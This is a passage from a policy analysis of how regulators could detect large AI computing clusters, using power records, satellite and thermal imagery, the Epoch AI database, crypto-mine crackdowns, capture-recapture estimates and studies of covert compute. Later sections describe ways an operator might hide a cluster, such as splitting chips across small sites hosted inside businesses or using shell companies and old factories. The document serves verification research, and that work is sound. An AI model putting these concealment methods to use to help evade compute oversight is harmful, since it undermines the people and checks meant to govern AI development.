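Infrared images could show whether a site is running, since nearly all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check when a site has started up. Infrared seems less useful for searching a whole country for clusters. The free images from the US Landsat satellites have thermal pixels about 100 metres across, so a single pixel may mix a data centre's roof with the car park beside it. Factories also give off heat, as do dark roofs after a sunny day.

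Analysts will also need training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a similar model but sells it privately.

### Epoch AI's map of large data centres

Epoch AI's public database is the best available evidence of what outsiders can find without legal powers. It covered 13 US sites at its launch, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and now covers 96 around the world, most of them in the United States. Together, these sites can supply 15.1 GW to their computing equipment, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads.

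Epoch first finds a site through news, company announcements, social media, other databases or images. It then collects permits and images to learn when the site opened and how large it is. If it doesn't know how many chips are inside, it estimates the power from the cooling equipment:

computing power supply (MW) = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power (MW) = computing power supply × peak overhead

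The capacity of each unit comes from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch sets the peak overhead at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for most others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost the same capacity. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model to fit those cases, so they are not an independent test. Epoch estimates that a given power figure has an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

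Errors can be larger if analysts mistake the type of equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated the building's power at 1.5 GW, which was implausible for its size. Using several kinds of evidence reduces this risk. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

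If a power estimate can be off by a factor of 1.4, a regulator may not be able to tell whether a site near a legal threshold reaches it. Suppose the regulator counts 36 cooling units of 1.5 MW each, or 54 MW of cooling. With a cooling overhead of 1.2 and a peak overhead of 1.4, the computing equipment can draw 45 MW and the whole site 63 MW. Given the possible error, the true total is probably between 45 and 88 MW. A site full of B200s needs 45 MW to reach the threshold in the US proposal, so this one would reach it even at the low end. If it is full of H100s, it would need 70 MW and might fall short. The regulator would have to ask the operator or visit the site.

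Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because the figure depends on an estimate of all the AI chips ever sold and put to use.

This figure does not show what share of clusters a determined search would find, because Epoch prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has only begun to expand outside the United States. Epoch also relies on public information, whereas a regulator could demand utilities' customer lists.

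However, many of Epoch's sites were easy to find because somebody had announced or reported them. Epoch acknowledges that it will miss obscure sites and that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. An unregistered cluster is more likely to be one of these obscure or smaller sites. Epoch also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Searching outwards from known data centres is therefore worthwhile, since developers tend to build where power and fibre are available.

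### The US search for cryptocurrency mines

The closest practical test of these methods is the search for cryptocurrency mines, which also fill buildings with computers that use a lot of power. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to measure how much electricity US mines used. It had to find them among millions of electricity customers, and miners could load their machines into containers and move to wherever power was cheaper.

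EIA built its list from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress. It found 137 mines but had both a location and a capacity for only 52. For 101 of the 137, it estimated a combined maximum demand of 10,275 MW, about 2.3 per cent of average US demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cautions that EIA's map is incomplete.

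EIA also estimated US electricity use for Bitcoin mining by multiplying a Cambridge University estimate of the world total by the US share of mining, about 38 per cent. The result was 25 to 91 TWh a year, or 0.6 to 2.3 per cent of US electricity consumption. The mines on EIA's list would use about 70 TWh a year if they ran at 80 per cent of capacity, which is within that range.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. At the January 2022 US share of 38 per cent, Cambridge's central estimate of 120 TWh would put US use at only about 45 TWh, and EIA's partial list already seems to account for more than that. Companies may have reported capacities that were too high, or the US share may have grown since then. A 2024 industry survey cited by the Congressional Research Service put the US share of respondents' power use at 75 per cent. At that share, the central estimate would put US use at 90 TWh,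 and EIA's list would be missing at least a fifth of it. The survey covered only about half of the network, so the US share remains uncertain.

To get better data, EIA planned a compulsory monthly survey from February to July 2024. The White House budget office approved it on 26 January under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comments. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued.

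*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), issued on 23 February by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, temporarily barred EIA from collecting the data. The judge found that the facts offered to show an emergency "fall far short of justifying such an action". EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The judge called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

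The parties settled on 1 March. According to the Climate Litigation Database, EIA agreed to destroy the data it had received and to publish a new notice of the proposed survey, and the plaintiffs dropped their request for a longer injunction. EIA later discontinued the emergency survey.

EIA lost because it took a procedural shortcut and underestimated the work of responding. The court did not rule that the government could never ask miners for this information. A cluster regulator should test its form on a few operators first, publish a realistic estimate of how long it takes to complete, and allow public comments before its first deadline.

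### Unlicensed mines in Kuwait

Kuwait's electricity ministry looked for cryptocurrency mines in homes by comparing smart-meter data with typical household consumption, according to The Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown*. Once it confirmed that a home was being used for mining, it disconnected the power. The authorities identified more than 1,000 suspected sites, with abnormal electricity use as a key indicator, according to TechSpot's *Kuwait declares cryptocurrency mining illegal amid power crisis*.

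In Al-Wafrah, in southern Kuwait, the ministry found about 100 homes used for cryptocurrency mining, some of which consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. After a security operation in April 2025, electricity consumption in the area fell by 55 per cent within about a week, Reuters reported in *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025).

That is strong evidence that the ministry had found real mines, although other miners may have caused some of the fall by switching off to avoid a raid. It does not show how many of the 1,000 suspected sites were false alarms, or how many mines the ministry missed. Kuwait also had no law specifically on mining, so miners had no clear duty to obtain a licence at the time of the search.

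The method worked because a mine stands out among homes. An AI cluster is more likely to be in an industrial area, where a load of 20 MW is not unusual, so comparing it with its neighbours would reveal little. It would be better to list every customer above a fixed load and ask what each one does. In Irkutsk, Russia, officials also look for changes in grid load and then send an inspector, according to ForkLog's *Russia Begins Identifying ‘Home’ Miners for Liability*. A sudden increase would be a useful sign of an AI cluster too, especially at an old factory.

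### Energy surveys of US data centres

EIA has since returned to the subject more cautiously, starting voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 of data centres in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies operating there and asked each to report on at least one data centre. A company with ten sites could therefore choose to report on only one, which makes the pilots unsuitable for finding sites, though acceptable for testing survey questions. The agency told Congress that it planned a mandatory survey afterwards, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

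On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover data centres whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). It would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, as 商傳媒 notes. EIA expects 1,400 respondents and about 8.7 hours of work for each, compared with the 30 minutes it had estimated for miners. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice does not list the questions or make clear whether companies would have to answer.

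The 1 MW threshold is low enough to include any cluster an AI regulator is likely to care about. But the survey would collect figures for the previous year, so a cluster that opened in January 2027 might not appear until 2028. EIA would also publish only totals, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. That law generally prevents agencies from using answers collected for statistics to enforce other rules, so the regulator probably could not get the list of sites.

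The regulator could still use the totals to check its own count. If EIA counted 90 data centres in a state and the regulator knew of only 60, it would know to search harder there. To get names and addresses, it would need its own right to see utilities' records.

### Whose chips are inside

Power records and images can show that a site is probably a large data centre, but not who owns the chips. The permit may be in a developer's name and the electricity bill in a landlord's. Even after studying a site in detail, Epoch sometimes doesn't know who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

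The type of chip is also uncertain, and it can greatly affect how much computing power a site has per megawatt. Epoch usually infers the type from what the owner is known to have bought, which would not work for an operator nobody has identified. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW for its computers, and Epoch estimates that it has the computing power of about 820,000 H100s. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis has 946 MW for its computers but an estimated computing power of 1.1 million H100s, about one and a half times as much per megawatt.

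Satellite images also cannot show how the chips are connected. Epoch counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, usually when they are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. One site on its map could therefore be one cluster or several under a law that defines clusters by network speed.

From outside, a cluster that trains AI models looks the same as one that runs finished models for customers. This matters less if the law sets its threshold by what the cluster could do, because the operator has to register either way. If the duty to register depends on training, the regulator needs the operator's job records or its customers' reports. In both cases, the regulator's next step is to send the landlord and the electricity customer a written notice asking who owns the computers, and to inspect the site if their answers do not fit its power use.

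## Estimate how many are still missing

After working through its lists, customs records and doubtful sites, an authority knows how many declarers it found, but not how many it missed. It can gauge this by checking how often two separate searches find the same companies. If the second search turns up mostly companies the first one found, few are probably left. The survey's yield, such as Australia's one in twenty, is a worse measure because it depends mainly on how widely the office sent the survey.

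### Compare two lists

Biologists use this idea to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. The method is called capture-recapture, and the formula is:

total = (list A × list B) ÷ overlap

Suppose an authority uses customs data to find 60 firms that owe declarations and a trade association's list to find 80, with 40 firms found both ways. The customs data then include half of the 80 firms found through the association. If they also include half of all the other firms that owe declarations, the 60 firms are half the total, so the total is 120. The authority already knows of 60 + 80 − 40 = 100 firms, so 20 are still missing.

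Both lists should cover the same year and contain only firms that the authority has confirmed as declarers. Matching errors have a large effect. If officials fail to notice that five firms appear on both lists under different names, the overlap drops to 35 and the estimate rises to 137. With lists of this size, chance alone gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 105 to 134 firms, so between 5 and 34 could be missing.

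### Lists that miss the same firms

The formula works only if being on one list makes a firm neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Real lists usually fail this condition, because large firms are more likely than small ones both to import chemicals and to join an association. In the invented example below, each list contains 80 per cent of large firms but only 20 per cent of small ones.

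| Firms | True number | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Small | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| All together | 150 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 100 |

An authority that pools all the firms estimates a total of 100. It knows of 84, so it thinks 16 are missing, when 66 actually are. The estimate is too low because firms on one list are more likely to be on another, which makes the overlap too large. Here the authority can correct the error by estimating large and small firms separately. It could also separate industries, since foam makers and chemical makers appear on different lists.

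The estimate is too high when one list contains mostly importers and the other mostly firms that buy domestically, because too few firms then appear on both. This error is less common than an underestimate. It is also less harmful, because it only makes the authority search for longer than it needs to.

Neither correction helps with firms that are on no list. If another 30 firms neither import nor join the association, the counts are still 60, 80 and 40, and the estimate stays at 120 instead of 150. Firms that conceal their work are likely to be among those 30.

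To count firms that no record mentions, the authority can build a second list without using existing records. It could choose a few industrial areas at random, visit every site there that might be large enough to owe a declaration, and check how many of the declarable sites it already knew about. If it finds 12 declarable sites and already knew about 9, its list covers about 75 per cent, so 100 known firms imply a total of about 133. Twelve sites are too few for a precise estimate, and most visits will find nothing to declare, but none of the other methods can count these firms.

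### What the UK and Indian figures show

Authorities more often publish how many companies declared each year. That number can change because the industry changed or because detection did, so it isn't a reliable measure of the search. The table shows how many UK organisations filed in selected years, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

| Year of filing | Discrete organic chemicals | Schedule 2 | National totals |
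|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 132 | 9 | Not collected |
| 1998 | 153 | 9 | Not collected |
| 2004 | 142 | 11 | 281 |
| 2006 | 134 | 14 | 285 |
| 2008 | 111 | 12 | 200 |
| 2010 | 106 | 14 | 193 |
| 2012 | 100 | 18 | 289 |
| 2025 | 66 | 9 | 253 |

The department does not explain any of the changes, so the reasons have to be inferred from the pattern. The number of filers for discrete organic chemicals rose by 21 between 1997 and 1998. Chemical plants take years to build, so most of the 21 were probably already operating and had missed the first round.

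The number of filers for the national totals rose from 193 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, but this isn't good evidence of better detection, because there were already 281 in 2004 and most of the rise reversed an earlier fall. The number dropped by 30 per cent between the 2006 and 2008 filings. The 2008 filings covered activity in 2007, so the recession that followed can't explain the drop. It is more likely that the authority changed whom it asked or how it counted than that almost a third of the country's traders and users disappeared and came back.

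There is one hint that the search also improved. Schedule 2 filers rose from 12 in 2009 to 19 in 2013, while filers for discrete organic chemicals fell from 111 to 93. A more thorough search for users of scheduled chemicals could produce that combination, whereas general growth in the chemical industry would not.

The number of organisations declaring discrete organic chemicals has long been falling, by about 3 per cent a year on average. The decline is steady enough to fit plant closures, but it doesn't rule out companies that stopped filing without saying so. The department could settle this by publishing how many of the organisations that left had closed, how many had dropped below the threshold, and how many had not replied.

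India's numbers moved the other way. NACWC's *Declarations* lists 415 declared facilities for 2007, 582 for 2009 and 680 for 2023 (the accompanying text gives 679). The total rose by 167 in the first two years and by only 98 in the next fourteen. NACWC gives no reasons either. But India's Act came into force in July 2005, and a 40 per cent rise soon afterwards looks much more like an authority finding existing plants than companies building new ones. The slower growth since then could mostly reflect a real increase in the number of plants that must declare.

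An authority can replace such guesses with a measurement by asking every new declarer when it first crossed a threshold. It can then calculate how good its list was in an earlier year:

past coverage = sites declared then ÷ sites now known to have been declarable then

If all 167 of the sites India added were already declarable in 2007, the 2007 list included 71 per cent of the known sites that should have been on it. If only half were, it included 83 per cent. Both figures are upper limits, because they leave out sites that nobody has found yet.

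### States that declare late or not at all

By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had filed their declarations on past activities for 2025, four fewer than the year before. Six of the 72 reported that they had nothing to declare. Three weeks after the deadline, the total was still 72, according to the OPCW (2026).

The same states tend to be late. Of the 90 that eventually declared activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline. The lists in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025) show that 12 of the 21 had also been late for 2023. Singapore was less than a week late both times, while Serbia took until July or August. A few days' delay is no evidence of how well a state searches for companies, but a delay of several months is more worrying because an authority that can't collect forms from known companies on time is unlikely to be finding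 new ones.

These filings also show how badly capture-recapture can fail. For 2023, 88 states declared activities, and for 2024, 90 did. Since 85 states are on both lists, the formula gives 88 × 90 ÷ 85, or about 93. That is also the number of states on at least one list, so by this estimate no state is missing.

Trade data suggest otherwise. Of the 124 member states that took part in Schedule 3 trade in 2023, at least 31 declared no activities in either year. Some of them may have owed nothing, but the formula can't count the rest, because a state that files one year usually files the next. An authority would undercount missing companies in the same way if it compared this year's company filings with last year's.

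The OPCW's annual report has no count of undeclared civilian plants. After 108 of its 200 industry inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that declarations include more information, and three inspected plants turned out not to be subject to inspection. These figures measure the quality of declarations from known sites, not how many sites are missing.

The closest thing to an audit of undeclared sites comes from Syria's weapons programme. Over about ten years, OPCW experts questioned gaps in the government's declaration, and Syria amended it 20 times, adding one production facility and four research facilities. The government fell in December 2024, and 19 of the experts' 26 issues were still open at the end of that month. By April 2026, the OPCW had visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that may have been involved. An official told the Security Council in March 2026 that at least two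 of the locations visited in 2025 could be declarable (Rev).

The case is a poor guide to ordinary companies, but it shows that years of questions and site visits can miss most of a programme when the state itself is hiding it.

### Could a large AI cluster stay hidden?

Researchers answer this question differently, largely because they assume different things about the cluster's size, who is hiding it and who is helping the searchers.

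Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are among the more pessimistic. They conclude that searchers can mostly find sites that nobody tries to hide, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW. Below that size, the number of candidate sites grows quickly. They cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

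The 10 MW limit rests on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single test can't establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

They say, without giving a probability, that if the operator does try to hide the site, searchers can't rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. For a rough ceiling, they note that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and that much of the rest is probably traceable. That leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which is not very reassuring because they would fill ten clusters of 100,000.

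*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and notes that some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to run a cluster without drawing on the public grid. The computing power chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 32 MW three years later.

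*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspections, suppliers' documents and aerial images should help, but well-guarded sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden would be hard to find with them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater sites are. It aimed to assess heat, sound and images as ways of finding them.

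Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic but assumes the searchers have far more help. The paper assumes that they are in the United States, can trust data from the grid and from customers' meters, and can inspect any business. It also assumes that the operator buys all its power from the grid. To train a model with 10^27 operations in two years at a single site, the operator would need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW. Only about fifty US industrial sites use enough power to disguise that load, so inspectors could visit all of them.

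The operator might therefore split the chips among many small sites that work independently and exchange results occasionally. The smallest site that Parshall considers has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kW, about as much as 20 homes. It would stand out if it had its own meter, because it runs day and night. If it shared a meter with a business that uses at least five times as much power, it would not stand out, and inspectors would have to visit such businesses at random.

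The chance of success depends on the share of possible hosts they visit:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − share of hosts visited)^(number of hidden sites)

Splitting a cluster across small sites makes each site harder to find, but it makes the network easier to discover because inspectors need to find only one. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 of the small sites, and Parshall estimates that 235,000 US businesses could host one. If inspectors visited 2,649 of these businesses a year for two years, they would cover only 2.25 per cent of them but have only about a 5 per cent chance of missing all 131 sites.

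The table gives Parshall's less favourable case, in which small sites may also be inside much larger businesses. For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator conducts about 30,000 inspections a year.

| Operations in the training run | Visits a year for a 90% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10^26 | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10^27 | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

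These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors overlook them half the time, they need about twice as many visits. The figures are also for finding one site, which would reveal that a network exists but not where its other sites are. The 131 sites would hold only about 2,100 chips in total, so a law that requires registration of clusters of 8,000 H100s or more would not cover them even if it counted them as one cluster.

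Parshall's best practical evidence comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 H100s. The power company cut theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing meter readings at different points in its network, a method Malaysia's utility has also tried. Because this method detects stolen electricity, it would not reveal a cluster whose electricity is metered and paid for.

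How high the odds need to be depends on what the operator stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, under which cheating stops being worthwhile once:

chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If an operator values a secret model at nine times the penalty, the chance of detection must be at least 90 per cent to deter it. A regulator can reduce the chance needed by raising the penalty, which may be cheaper than thousands of extra inspections.

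In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI. A country's covert project wins only if it stays undetected and also progresses fast enough, and the group puts the chance of that below 10 per cent. This does not imply a 90 per cent chance of detection. If a project had a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 15 per cent chance of then progressing fast enough, its chance of winning would be 7.5 per cent, but the chance of detecting it would be only 50 per cent.

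The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A private company that buys electricity from a utility that cooperates with the regulator would find it hard to hide 20,000 chips in one place for two years, but a government with its own power plants and closed military sites might manage it. Neither claim has been tested in practice, because nobody has yet searched for a large AI cluster that its owner was trying to hide.

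### Combine several checks

Since every method misses something, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends using several, so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. A regulator might use chip sales, electricity records and satellite images. If each finds 70 per cent of clusters, and what one misses has no bearing on what the others miss, then:

share missed by all three = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent

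Together the three checks would find about 97 per cent, even though each is mediocre alone, but only if they fail independently. An operator that hides from one check will try to hide from all of them. It may buy second-hand chips through a shell company, put them in an old factory that already uses a lot of power, and leave the outside of the building unchanged.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, 80 in the open and 20 hidden. Each check finds 85 per cent of the open ones but only 10 per cent of the hidden ones.

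| | Open clusters | Hidden clusters | All clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by each check | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Found by at least one of three | 80 | 5 | 85 |

Each check still finds 70 per cent, but together they find 85 per cent instead of 97, and almost all of the 15 they miss are hidden. Capture-recapture would not reveal the problem, because applying it to any two of the checks would give an estimated total of about 84, and those two checks would already have found 82.

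Capture-recapture also works poorly when there are few clusters. If 8 appear in sales records, 10 in electricity records and 7 in both, the regulator knows of 11 clusters and the estimated total is 11.4. If one of the seven matches is a mistake, the regulator knows of 12 and the estimate is 13.3. The regulator can't tell whether a cluster is missing, and a single missing cluster may be all that matters. It would do better to follow up each unexplained chip purchase and each unexplained electrical load.

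The regulator can make its checks more independent by choosing ones that are hard to evade in the same way. An operator that generates its own power does not appear in the utility's records but needs fuel and generators. One that builds underground avoids satellites but still has to buy chips. Concealment also requires workers such as electricians and technicians, any of whom could report it, so a reward for whistleblowers would be a useful addition to three checks that all rely on records or images.

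The regulator could test how well its search finds concealed clusters by asking a few cooperative operators to disguise real ones, then counting how many its staff find without being told where to look. If staff found 3 out of 10, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the regulator would have to repeat the test. The test would probably also overstate the detection rate, because volunteers have less reason to hide their clusters carefully than operators who face a penalty.
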